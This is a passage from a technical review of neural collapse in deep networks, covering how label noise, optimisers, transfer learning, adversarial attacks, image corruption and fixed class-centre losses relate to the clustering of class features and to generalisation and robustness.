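Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, trained networks on two-class subsets of MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They gave random labels to between 2.5 and 40 per cent of the training images. With two classes, about half of the random labels were correct, so at most about 20 per cent of all labels were wrong. The networks had nine hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each, enough to memorise the wrong labels. The results are averages over ten runs.

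To fit a truck labelled "ship", the network has to send its image far away from other trucks, although nothing visible sets it apart from them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure memorisation as the total distance between the feature vectors of the relabelled images and the place where new images of the same true class land:

$$\text{mem} = \sum_{i\ \text{relabelled}} \|h(x_i) - h^*_{c(i)}\| ,$$

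where $c(i)$ is the true class of image $i$ and $h^*_c$ is the average feature vector of the test images of class $c$.

Networks that memorised more had looser clusters on the test images. For cross-entropy, the square root of the NC1 measure on test images rose roughly linearly with memorisation, as long as memorisation was not too high. Nguyen and colleagues call this loosening "dilation". They propose that a feature map which has learned to pull similar images apart also maps new images less consistently.

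They also tried label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain. With two classes and their setting of 0.1, the target probability for the labelled class is 0.95 instead of 1. At the same level of label noise, networks trained this way memorised less, had tighter test clusters, and were more accurate on every dataset and noise level except the lowest noise levels on CIFAR-10. A given amount of memorisation went with the same loosening of the test clusters under both losses, but the relationship was different for squared error.

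Label smoothing is relevant to the 2020 claim because it can improve accuracy and is also known to intensify neural collapse on training images, as Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) note in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. However, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to reduced memorisation of wrong labels, and their explanation does not involve tighter training clusters.

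### Different optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that uses the gradient of the loss to update the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam rescales each weight's update so that weights with small and large gradients move by similar amounts. LBFGS also estimates the curvature of the loss.

Zhu and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three optimisers, including LBFGS. All three produced collapse, but the networks had notably different test accuracies. The training labels were correct, so artificial labels can't explain the difference. They conclude that many different networks can give the same collapsed features for the training images, and that generalisation depends on which of these networks the optimiser finds. However, they used the default version of LBFGS and acknowledge that other versions might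 do better.

In a much larger study, *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that some optimisers do not produce full collapse. They did about 3,900 training runs with small ResNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next one.

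How the optimiser applied weight decay mattered most. The original Adam adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales the sum ("coupled" decay). AdamW, a popular variant, rescales the gradient first and then shrinks the weights separately ("decoupled" decay). Networks trained with Adam often collapsed, while those trained with AdamW stayed much further from full collapse, even with far stronger weight decay.

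Part of the reason is easy to work out from the sum of the last layer's weight vectors. In a simplex the vectors cancel out, so full collapse requires this sum to go to zero. With cross-entropy, a training image with feature vector $h$ changes the weight vector of class $c$ by

$$\eta\,(y_c - p_c)\,h ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_c$ is the predicted probability of the class, and $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise. The $y_c$ add up to 1 and so do the $p_c$, which means that the changes cancel across classes. Under SGD, no training image can alter the sum. Only weight decay can, and it shrinks the sum at every step. Without momentum, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005 multiply the sum by 0.99995 each time. After 60,000 steps, about 5 per cent of it is left.

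Adam's rescaling upsets this balance. Suppose an update would raise the correct class by 0.9 and lower each of nine others by 0.1, for a total change of zero. If rescaling makes all ten move by the same amount, one up and nine down, the sum falls by eight times that amount. With coupled decay, the decay term can eventually outweigh the gradient and reverse such steps, which decoupled decay can't do. Zhao and colleagues prove that in a simplified model with decoupled decay, the sum never returns to zero.

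The calculation for SGD holds for any images and labels, so at least this part of neural collapse follows mechanically from the optimiser's settings. A network can develop it without learning anything useful about the images.

Zhao and colleagues also used this finding to vary collapse while changing little else. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on MNIST with a mixture of the two kinds of weight decay, keeping the total at 0.0005. As they increased the coupled share from zero to 100%, the weight vectors and class centres moved steadily closer to the ideal pattern. Validation accuracy, measured on images kept out of training, hardly changed.

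This is good evidence against a causal effect, with two reservations. Networks of this kind usually classify more than 99 per cent of MNIST images correctly, so any improvement would be hard to detect. The clearest changes were in the simplex shape of the centres (NC2) and their alignment with the weights (NC3), so the experiment is weaker evidence about within-class shrinkage.

A network can have some of the four properties of collapse without the others. Zhao and colleagues compared the runs with the best NC3 value for each optimiser. The AdamW network had within-class variation of 0.01 on their scale, slightly lower than the 0.02 for SGD, and its centres were closer to a simplex. But its last layer was much less well aligned with the centres, with an NC3 value of 0.49 against 0.13 for SGD. AdamW therefore did not produce the full pattern of collapse, but it can produce parts of it.

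The nearest-class-centre rule (NC4) was the least informative of the four properties. It held whenever training accuracy approached 100 per cent, whether or not the other three did, so checking it on training images adds almost nothing to knowing that the network has fitted them. Zhao and colleagues left it out of their main analysis as redundant.

### Suppressing the clusters directly

Han and colleagues varied within-class clustering, which the MNIST experiment mostly leaves unresolved. They added a penalty to the loss to keep the clusters of CIFAR-10 training images loose. They measured looseness with a version of the class-distance normalised variance, summed over all pairs of classes. The penalty raised this measure considerably, but validation accuracy stayed as high as in ordinary training. They report that networks pushed towards collapse generalised equally well.

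This is the most direct test of whether collapse causes accuracy, and it shows that collapse does not, at least for this dataset. Some looser kind of separation may still matter. Feature vectors can spread out in directions that do not affect the decision, which raises the measure without bringing any image closer to a boundary. A penalty could therefore break up the tight clusters while leaving the classes well separated.

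Han and colleagues also studied when clustering happens. They trained a small transformer for a million steps on arithmetic with remainders, a task known for grokking. The clustering measure, which falls as clustering increases, began to fall long before the network generalised, while it was still only memorising its training examples. The measure fell sharply again when accuracy on new examples finally rose.

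They argue that a different property, flatness, matters more. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, and their measure of flatness corrects for the size of the weights. In the arithmetic task, flatness appeared only when the network began to generalise. Penalising flat solutions delayed generalisation, even in image and language networks that normally show no such delay.

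They also prove that collapse leads to flatness under standard assumptions, which could explain why collapsed networks are so often accurate. Collapse would be one way to reach a flat solution, and the CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that there are others, because suppressing the clusters left flatness unchanged. But flatness alone does not guarantee accuracy. The features of the training examples must also represent those of new examples well, which is not the case in a network trained on random labels.

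### New tasks

Collapse could be harmful when people reuse a trained feature map for different classes, because a network that maps all images of a class to the same point has discarded the differences between those images.

Hui and colleagues show how bad this could get. Take ten equally common classes and merge them into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. Train a network to tell only the two groups apart, and suppose that it reaches full test collapse, even in the weak form. Every new image then has one of two feature vectors. A classifier that works from these features can give at most two different answers, so it can be right about at most two of the ten classes:

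$$\text{accuracy} \ \le\ \frac{2}{10} = 20\%.$$

Real networks do not reach full test collapse, so Hui and colleagues tested a milder version of it. For MNIST, they trained a network to separate odd from even digits, using 1,000 images. For CIFAR-10, they trained one to separate animals from objects, using 20,000 images from eight classes. They saved copies of each network at different stages of training, gave each copy a new last layer, and trained the whole network on the original ten digits or eight image classes.

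Copies with more collapse on the training data did worse on the new task, even though the whole network was retrained. Such retraining can restore distinctions that the first task had removed, so the limit of 20 per cent doesn't apply here.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of collapse. The more collapsed copies had also trained for longer on the first task, and long training may make a network harder to retrain for other reasons. The MNIST results also rest on only 100 test images, so an accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 results, with 2,000 test images, are more reliable.

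Harun and colleagues compared layers within one network instead of stages of training. They trained a 17-layer VGG on a hundred ImageNet classes, froze it, and used the features from different layers to learn the classes of four other datasets. They call performance on these datasets "OOD (out-of-distribution) generalization", which is different from accuracy on new images of the original classes. Layers with stronger collapse performed worse, with a correlation of −0.60. Depth may account for some of this correlation, because later layers are usually more collapsed and more specialised.

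Stronger collapse did help networks recognise images that belong to none of the classes they know, with a correlation of 0.77. If the known classes occupy tight clusters, an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall outside all of them.

To get both benefits, Harun and colleagues split the network. They keep the features for new tasks spread out with the penalty

$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\Big(\min_{i\ne n}\|\bar z_n-\bar z_i\|\Big),$$

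where the $\bar z_n$ are the feature vectors of a batch of $N$ images, scaled to length 1. The penalty grows as each image's nearest neighbour gets closer. If all these distances shrink to a tenth, it rises by 2.3. Later layers then encourage collapse for recognising unfamiliar images. They report that the combined method does well at both tasks on several datasets and network designs, which suggests that the harm to transfer is more than a side effect of longer training or greater depth.

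These results seem to contradict Galanti, György and Hutter, who argue that collapse helps with new classes. The number of training classes partly explains the disagreement. A network trained on two merged groups can ignore nearly everything about an image, whereas one trained on 60 classes has to make many more distinctions, some of which will be useful for other classes. The 20 per cent limit also concerns the same images with finer labels, and collapse on the original classes does not determine where a network places images of completely different things.

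### Language models

The best evidence for a positive link comes from language models. These models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it, which is a classification problem with one class per token. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) define a token's class centre as the average feature vector of all the contexts that precede that token.

They trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models. The conditions differ greatly from those of the 2020 study. There are 29,233 classes, but the models have at most 1,024 features, so a simplex can fit no more than 1,025 classes. Zero training error is also impossible, because the same words can have different continuations. For example, more than half of the stories begin "Once upon a time", but only about three quarters of these continue with a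 comma.

Wu and Papyan compared 230 models with between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters, trained for up to ten epochs. Larger and longer-trained models had less within-class variation, more evenly spread centres, and lower loss on validation text. But larger models usually predict better anyway, so the link between collapse and lower loss could be a side effect of size.

They therefore trained 21 copies of one design, with two layers and 768 features, for one epoch each. The copies differed only in the random seed that shuffled the training data. The table shows how much of the variation in validation loss is associated with each property. The p-value is the chance of finding a correlation at least as strong if the losses were paired with the models at random.

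| Property | R² with validation loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class variation (NC1) | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of centres (NC2) | 0.03 | 0.487 |
| Equal angles between centres (NC2) | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even spread of centres over a sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of weights with centres (NC3) | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Uniformity of that alignment across tokens | 0.00 | 0.978 |
| Agreement with the nearest-class-centre rule (NC4) | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

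Controlling for model size changed the results. Across the 230 models, more uniform alignment was linked to lower loss, but there was no such link among models of equal size. Alignment itself had almost no link to loss across sizes, but a moderate one among the 21 same-size copies.

Five of the seven properties are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With seven tests, a stricter threshold of 0.05/7, or about 0.007, is more appropriate. Three properties are significant at that level: the even spread of the centres, the alignment of the weights, and agreement with the nearest-class-centre rule. Within-class variation, which is what most of the image studies mean by collapse, is not significant at the stricter threshold.

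Wu and Papyan measured agreement with the nearest-class-centre rule on validation text. They found that models whose features for new text fit the rule tend to predict new text better. This leaves open whether collapse on training data would also predict better performance on new text.

Wu and Papyan suggest that collapse may independently contribute to generalisation. Their experiment can't establish this, because they did not change collapse directly, and a lucky order of the training data could improve both the geometry and the predictions. They also caution that the 21 copies all have the same small architecture and were trained for a single epoch with weak weight decay.

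The single epoch may help explain why the language results look more favourable than those for images. An image classifier in the terminal phase has been trained on the same pictures hundreds of times, and its features for them cluster far more tightly than its features for new ones. A language model trained on each story only once has had little chance to memorise it, so its features for training text and new text are probably much more alike. Collapse measured on the training text would therefore be close to test collapse.

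## What random noise and adversarial attacks do to collapsed networks

DeepFool measures how far an attack has to move an image to change the network's answer, but not what happens to the collapsed features. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks until the features collapsed, made small changes to the training images, and checked whether the clusters and the simplex remained.

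The experiments used a VGG and an 18-layer ResNet, mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs each. Training lasted 400 epochs, continuing well after the networks reached zero training error. The main attack was PGD, with ten steps of 2/255 per colour value and a limit of 8/255 on the total change to each value.

For comparison, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the same images. The two kinds of change are well matched in size. Over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical Euclidean length of

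$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74,$$

and the attack cannot exceed that length. If anything, the noise is the larger change, since it alters about a third of the values by more than the attack's limit.

### Same size, opposite effects

The noise hardly disturbed the collapsed features. For ordinary networks, the curves for noisy and unaltered images were so close that Su and colleagues left the noisy-image curves out of their graphs. Under the attack, accuracy fell to 0 per cent and the collapse disappeared. The attacked images, grouped by their correct labels, no longer clustered around class centres, and the centres no longer formed a simplex. Attacks with limits of 2/255 and 4/255 disrupted the geometry less.

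The factor of about 55 that follows from the result by Fawzi and colleagues could explain most of this difference. When an attack has a limit on each colour value, as here, the factor depends on the network's gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the gap between the correct class's score and another class's score, with one entry per colour value. A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the gap by about $\langle g,\delta\rangle$. With random noise, most of the 3,072 contributions cancel. An attacker chooses the sign of every change so that all of them lower the gap. If $\epsilon$ is both the standard deviation of the noise and the limit of the attack, the typical effect of the noise and the largest effect of the attack are

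$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k g_k^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 = \epsilon\textstyle\sum_k |g_k| .$$

The attack can change the gap 55 times as much as typical noise does if all entries of $g$ are equally large, and about 44 times as much if they follow a bell curve. Suppose the gap is 10 and the noise typically changes it by 0.5. The noise would have to be twenty times its typical size to change the answer, which never happens in practice, while the attack can lower the gap by 22 in the bell-curve case.

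This treats the network as linear near the image, so it is only a rough guide. It does not involve class centres, so any network whose gradient is spread over many colour values should tolerate random noise far better than attacks, whether or not it has collapsed. The noise result therefore fits the 2020 claim about random noise but does not show that collapse caused the tolerance. The noise was also mild, and the main measurements used training images.

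The attack result bears on the puzzle that the DeepFool studies left open. The VGG networks had batch normalisation, like the networks in those studies, and PGD reduced their accuracy to zero even though they had collapsed. This agrees with Humayun and colleagues' finding that networks with batch normalisation gain little robustness from longer training. The VGG networks may still have become harder to fool with much smaller changes, which a test at 8/255 cannot detect. But any gain that DeepFool measured in such networks is unlikely to have made them resistant to attacks of this commonly tested size.

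### Where the attacked images land

Su and colleagues then regrouped the attacked images by the class that the network now assigned to them. For each predicted class, the average feature vector of the attacked images pointed in nearly the same direction as the original centre of that class, although its length could be quite different. They call this "cluster leaping". The directions differed by roughly 11 degrees, whereas two centres in a ten-class simplex are 96.4 degrees apart. The deviations were also small on CIFAR-100, where the centres are 90.6 degrees apart.

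An attack of this kind only has to raise the loss for the correct class, so it is not obvious that the image should end up near any other centre. The gradient of the loss suggests a reason. With respect to the feature vector, it is

$$\sum_c p_c\,w_c - w_y ,$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Once a wrong class $j$ has nearly all the probability, this is close to $w_j - w_y$. Further steps then push the features towards the weight vector of class $j$ as well as away from that of the correct class. By NC3, the weight vector of class $j$ points along its centre.

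However, the average of the attacked images can point exactly at the dog centre even when no single image is close to it. Suppose the attacked images only just cross the boundary into "dog", so that an image of class $y$ ends up at $0.4\,\mu_y + 0.6\,\mu_{\text{dog}}$, with all centres measured from the global mean. Each image is then 36 degrees from the dog centre. But the nine other centres add up to $-\mu_{\text{dog}}$, so if equal numbers of images come from each of the nine classes, their average is $0.56\,\mu_{\text{dog}}$.

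A second experiment largely removes this worry. Su and colleagues used targeted attacks, which push an image towards a wrong class chosen in advance. They pushed every image towards the class after its own, and images of the last class towards the first. Each target class then received images from only one other class, so averaging over different classes could no longer create the alignment.

Every targeted attack succeeded. The average features of the attacked images again had the equal angles of a simplex and pointed close to the directions of the original centres. Their lengths were unequal, and the clusters were looser. Landing near a centre is less surprising when the attack aims at that class, but the result shows that a small change to the pixels can rotate the features almost all the way to another class.

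The nearest-class-centre rule then gives the wrong answer. For example, suppose the centres are at distance 1 from the global mean, and an attacked cat image has a feature vector of length $s$ that lies 11 degrees from the dog centre and at least 85 degrees from the cat centre. Its inner product is $0.98\,s$ with the dog centre and at most $0.09\,s$ with the cat centre. Because the centres have equal length, the nearest one has the largest inner product, so the rule classifies the image as a dog whatever $s$ is. The network makes the same mistake, so even perfect agreement with the rule does not protect it from the attack.

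The wide spacing of the centres doesn't help because the feature map is steep in the directions the attack finds, which is the Lipschitz problem again. To come within 11 degrees of the dog centre, the cat's feature vector has to move about 1 or more, while the change to the image has a length of at most 1.74. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are roughly 20 apart in pixels, and the centres of their classes are 1.49 apart in this example. The feature map therefore stretches the attacker's change at least seven times as much as it stretches the difference between two ordinary images.

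### What the early layers keep

Su and colleagues also examined the attacked images layer by layer, building a nearest-class-centre classifier at each layer from the average outputs for each class's training images. In the early layers of ordinary networks, the attacked images were about as tightly clustered as the unaltered ones, and the classifiers labelled about 40 per cent of them correctly, both for training images and for new ones. In the later layers, this accuracy disappeared.

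One plausible reason is that the early layers have not yet amplified the change. Suppose each layer makes the attacker's change 1.5 times as large relative to the distances between classes. The change would be 2.25 times as large after two layers and more than 25 times as large after eight. An altered image of a cat would then still have a cat-like representation in an early layer, but by the last layer its representation would be indistinguishable from a dog's.

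This does not make the early-layer classifiers robust. The attack followed the gradient of the whole network's loss, so it found changes that have a large effect on the final scores, whatever they do near the start. Someone who wanted to fool the classifier at layer $l$ would instead look for the change $\delta$ that maximises a quantity such as

$$\|h_l(x+\delta)-\mu_{y}\|^2 - \min_{c\ne y}\|h_l(x+\delta)-\mu_{c}\|^2 ,$$

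where $h_l$ is the output of layer $l$ and the centres are those of that layer. This becomes positive as soon as a wrong centre is the nearest, and its gradient is no harder to compute than that of the loss.

The 40 per cent is therefore accuracy against attacks made for a different classifier. Under the best possible attack of the same size, accuracy would be the same or lower. NIST asks for adaptive attacks in cases like this. Su and colleagues found that the early-layer classifiers of ordinary networks scored higher on attacked images than those of adversarially trained networks. They add that the two figures are not directly comparable, because each network faced attacks made against its own final layer, and successful attacks on the two kinds of network may look quite different in the early layers.

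### Networks trained on attacked images

Su and colleagues also used adversarial training, until the networks labelled all training images correctly, with and without an attack. The features of the unaltered images collapsed, and those of the attacked images did too, but less tightly. Both sets formed the same simplex. The angle between the two sets of centres first grew, as the network became accurate enough for attacks to lower its accuracy, and then shrank to almost zero. The nearest-class-centre rule now classified attacked training images correctly too.

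One would expect the network to collapse on the attacked images once it fits them, because this procedure uses them as the training images and networks can collapse on whatever they manage to fit, even with random labels. This collapse is therefore only weak evidence of a link between collapse and robustness.

It also holds only on the training set. On new images, accuracy under attack was below 40 per cent, and the features of attacked images did not form a simplex. Hui and colleagues found that ordinary networks collapse less on test images than on training images, and this gap was even larger after robust training.

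TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, is another way to train a robust network. Its loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(\tilde x)\big).$$

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image $x$. The second part measures how much the predicted probabilities for $x$ differ from those for an attacked version $\tilde x$, and its weight $\beta$ was 6 in these experiments. The second part does not use the correct label, so it is zero whenever the two sets of probabilities match, even if the prediction is wrong or very uncertain.

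Training with TRADES drove both parts of the loss towards zero, but the features did not approach a simplex. The measures of collapse, which fall as features collapse, stayed roughly ten times as high as after adversarial training on both unaltered and attacked images, even long after training error had reached zero. Su and colleagues found the same difference on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette.

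Collapse is not sufficient for robustness, since ordinary networks' training features collapsed and their accuracy under attack was zero. The TRADES networks are evidence that it is not necessary either, because they became robust while collapsing far less. This second conclusion is less secure because researchers have not agreed on how little collapse counts as none, as Kothapalli pointed out in another context. Only the first conclusion bears on the 2020 claim, since Papyan and colleagues never said that every robust network must collapse.

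A stronger kind of collapse would require the features of every version of an image that an attacker is allowed to produce to land near the correct centre. Adversarial training comes close to this on the training images, but accuracy under attack on new images is still poor. Extending the requirement to new images would guarantee robustness, but only because it would already require the network to classify attacked images correctly.

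### When longer training makes networks less robust

Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy usually improved in the terminal phase. In adversarial training, however, continuing for too long leads the network to make more mistakes on attacked new images, even as its loss on attacked training images keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained more than 75 networks for *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and called this effect robust overfitting.

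The table shows their results for networks trained and tested with $L_\infty$ attacks. It gives the percentage of attacked test images that the network misclassified, first at the best point during training and then at the end.

| Collection | Limit per colour value | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
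| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

With $L_2$ attacks, the increases ranged from 1.2 percentage points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet. Rice and colleagues picked the best point using the test images, so the lowest errors are slightly optimistic. But the difference on CIFAR-10 is 820 of the 10,000 test images, far too many for a lucky choice to explain.

On CIFAR-10, the error was lowest shortly after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, and then rose for most of the remaining training. When Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate more gradually, the curves became smoother, but the error still rose, and its lowest value was higher than with a sudden drop. The rise probably began before the networks fitted all the attacked training images, so it isn't purely an effect of the terminal phase.

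Rice and colleagues did not measure collapse, but Su and colleagues did, using the earlier study's attack settings. They saw collapse deepen on the training images during adversarial training, and they also observed robust overfitting on the test images. So in this setting, robustness on new images fell for part of training while collapse on the training images deepened.

Collapse is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because TRADES networks also overfit but barely collapse. When Rice and colleagues trained one to the end, its error on attacked test images rose from 44.1 to 50.6 per cent. The relationship in adversarial training was also inconsistent. Near the end of Su and colleagues' runs, accuracy on attacked test images rose again, while the class centres of those images moved further from the ideal simplex.

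The simplest remedy is to stop training early. This reduced the error of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to 43.2 per cent, about the same as the 43.4 per cent reported for TRADES, which had looked like a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues also tried several kinds of regularisation and data augmentation, but none worked better than early stopping alone. Adding unlabelled images could give a better network at some epochs, but the results varied wildly from one epoch to the next.

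*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the problem is much worse for networks trained against large changes. On CIFAR-10, the decline is relatively mild when changes are limited to 2/255. The paper also describes an earlier explanation based on label noise, in which a strong attack can alter an image enough that its original label no longer fits it well, so the network partly memorises unsuitable labels.

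*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names two leading factors found in experiments: memorisation of training examples that are hard to classify robustly, and solutions that are sharp rather than flat. Early stopping and averaging the weights over training help only partly. A shortage of data also contributes. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need many more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models.

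These explanations resemble findings from ordinary training. Nguyen and colleagues linked memorised wrong labels to looser clusters on new images, and Han and colleagues found that flatness matters more than collapse. Nobody has yet shown that the same mechanisms account for robust overfitting, but both fit the evidence better than the geometry of the training features does.

### Corrupted photographs

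Researchers often test how networks handle accidental image damage with CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which contain the usual test images with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions at five levels of severity. Most of the relevant studies cover test-time adaptation, in which a trained network adjusts itself to new, unlabelled images as they arrive. These studies include baseline figures for unadjusted networks.

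The supplement to *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* reports accuracy under 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. The average was 57.4 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, 28.6 per cent on CIFAR-100-C and 38.9 per cent on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy ranged from 89.0 per cent for changes in brightness to 33.7 per cent for Gaussian noise.

The last figure is consistent with the finding that Gaussian noise hardly disturbs a collapsed network, because that finding concerns mild noise on training images. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times that of the noise in the collapse experiments. The CIFAR-10-C images are also new to the network, and their features are less tightly clustered even without noise.

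Much of the damage seems to come from shifts in the strength of the signals inside the network, and the class geometry does not seem to be the main problem. Batch normalisation uses averages and spreads stored during training. Replacing these with values from the current batch of corrupted images raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 33.7 to 62.4 per cent, and average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 57.4 to 74.0 per cent. This change doesn't retrain the weights or use the class centres.

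Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, explain the loss of accuracy in terms of collapse. They measure the distance between an image's feature vector and the weight vector of a class, after scaling both to length 1:

$$d_{ij} = \left\| \frac{h_i}{\|h_i\|} - \frac{w_j}{\|w_j\|}\right\| .$$

On ImageNet-C, the features of misclassified images were far from the weight vector of the correct class and much closer to that of the wrong class. The difference widened as the noise or snow became more severe. The paper concludes that this misalignment is the main reason accuracy falls.

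Part of the finding is true by definition. If the weight vectors have equal lengths and there are no biases, the class with the highest score is the one with the smallest distance $d_{ij}$, so a misclassified image must be closer to the wrong weight vector than to the right one. The more informative results are that the difference grew with severity and that misclassified images were further from the weight vector of their predicted class than correctly classified images were. Corruption seems to move the features part of the way towards the wrong centre, whereas an attack moves them close to it.

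It's also unclear how far these networks had collapsed. Chen and colleagues say that the distance between training features and the correct weight vector goes to zero, but their supplementary graphs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show it still above 0.4 (an angle of 23 degrees) after 200 epochs. Their adaptation method, which pulls features towards likely weight vectors, averaged 78.2 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, 4.1 points better than updating only the batch normalisation values and 1.5 points better than the strongest competing method.

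*HOLE* (2025) describes a different kind of damage in a vision transformer on CIFAR-10-C. Its method links nearby feature vectors and counts the separate clusters that result. A late layer had 33 clusters with unaltered images and 128 under the strongest Gaussian noise. The clusters mostly still contained images of a single class, but each class had split into many small groups. Accuracy fell as the classes fragmented. With 33 clusters for ten classes, the network had not fully collapsed even on unaltered images, so the result may not apply to one that had.

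A less collapsed layer can classify corrupted images better than the most collapsed one, which suggests that tight clusters do not protect a network against corruption. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze an 18-layer ResNet and fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of each layer. Measured by class-distance normalised variance, the clusters were tightest in the layer just before the final one, even on corrupted images. When they fitted the classifiers to corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 69.9 per cent with features from that layer and 75.3 per cent with features from two layers earlier.

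The earlier layer produces eight times as many numbers per image, which could have given it an unfair advantage. When Uselis and Oh reduced every layer's output to 512 numbers, it still led by 74.6 to 69.9 per cent. Earlier layers also did better on CIFAR-10-C when the classifiers were trained only on unaltered images, by 2 to 5 percentage points across several network designs. However, the layer was still chosen using corrupted images.

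On CIFAR-100-C, the advantage of earlier layers was small. The best earlier layer of the ResNet gained 1.6 points when the classifiers were fitted to corrupted images, and a vision transformer did slightly worse with earlier layers. Depth affects more than collapse, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of collapse. But they show that more collapse within a network doesn't always mean more resistance to corruption.

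The evidence is mixed when collapse is measured on the corrupted images themselves. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds that adaptation methods with better accuracy on ImageNet-C often have tighter clusters and better alignment with the weight vectors. Clustering and accuracy have a similar link on ordinary test images.

The link between collapse and accuracy does not hold on VisDA-C, a benchmark in which networks are trained on computer-generated images and tested on real ones. A method called SHOT achieved fairly strong collapse there but poor accuracy, in some settings lower than that of the unadapted network. SHOT adapts the network using labels that the network itself predicts. If many of those labels are wrong, adaptation can gather images tightly around the wrong centres, which improves the measures of collapse while the network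 still misclassifies those images.

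## Networks built to have well-separated class centres

If widely spaced class centres protect a network against noise and attacks, building that spacing into a network should make it more robust. Several groups have tried this, two of them before Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse. These experiments can test whether the spacing causes robustness, if the attacks used are strong enough.

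### From the centre loss to fixed centres

In 2016, Wen and colleagues proposed the centre loss, which penalises the distance between an image's feature vector and the centre of its class:

$$L_{\text{centre}} = \tfrac12\,\|h(x)-\mu_y\|^2 .$$

With classes of equal size, the average of this loss over the training images is half the trace of the within-class variation:

$$\mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\ \tfrac12\,\|h_{i,c}-\mu_c\|^2 = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W).$$

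The trace is zero only when $\Sigma_W$ is zero, so the loss reaches its minimum exactly when every training image's feature vector equals its class centre, which is NC1.

The centre loss has no term that keeps the class centres apart. The centres move with the features during training, so a network can also bring the loss to zero by sending every image of every class to the same point. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, note that the centre loss on its own does shrink all features and centres to zero. People therefore combine it with cross-entropy, which separates the classes.

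Pang and colleagues instead choose the centres before training and never move them. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss is

$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac12\,\|h(x)-\mu^*_y\|^2 ,$$

where the fixed centres $\mu^*_c$ all have length 10 and the largest inner product between any two is as small as possible. With enough features, this arrangement is the simplex. The loss is therefore zero only in the fully collapsed state, with every training image at its own corner.

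With ten classes, the fixed centres are 14.9 apart, so a feature vector at its centre can move up to 7.45 in any direction without changing the decision. Doubling the centres' length to 20 would double this radius, but not necessarily the margin in pixel space.

Pang and colleagues give a different reason for expecting robustness. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that robust learning needs more images than a collection like CIFAR-10 contains. Pang and colleagues argue that packing feature vectors densely around their centres gives each image enough neighbours to learn from. But this density is in feature space, and moving the features of 5,000 cat photographs closer together adds no new photographs and provides no more information about the images that lie between them.

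### What fixed centres achieved

They trained 32-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/255. For the MMC networks, they adapted the attack to the new loss. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The table gives accuracy on test images in per cent. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

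| Training | Unaltered | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.6 | ≤ 1 | 52.0 |
| Cross-entropy plus centre loss | 92.8 | 4.3 | ≤ 1 | 55.4 |
| Cross-entropy with fixed simplex centres | 92.4 | 9.7 | ≤ 1 | 57.9 |
| MMC loss, random fixed centres | 92.3 | 18.4 | 20.9 | not reported |
| MMC loss, simplex centres | 92.7 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 69.3 |
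| Adversarial (targeted), cross-entropy | 83.7 | 47.8 | 69.8 | 82.2 |
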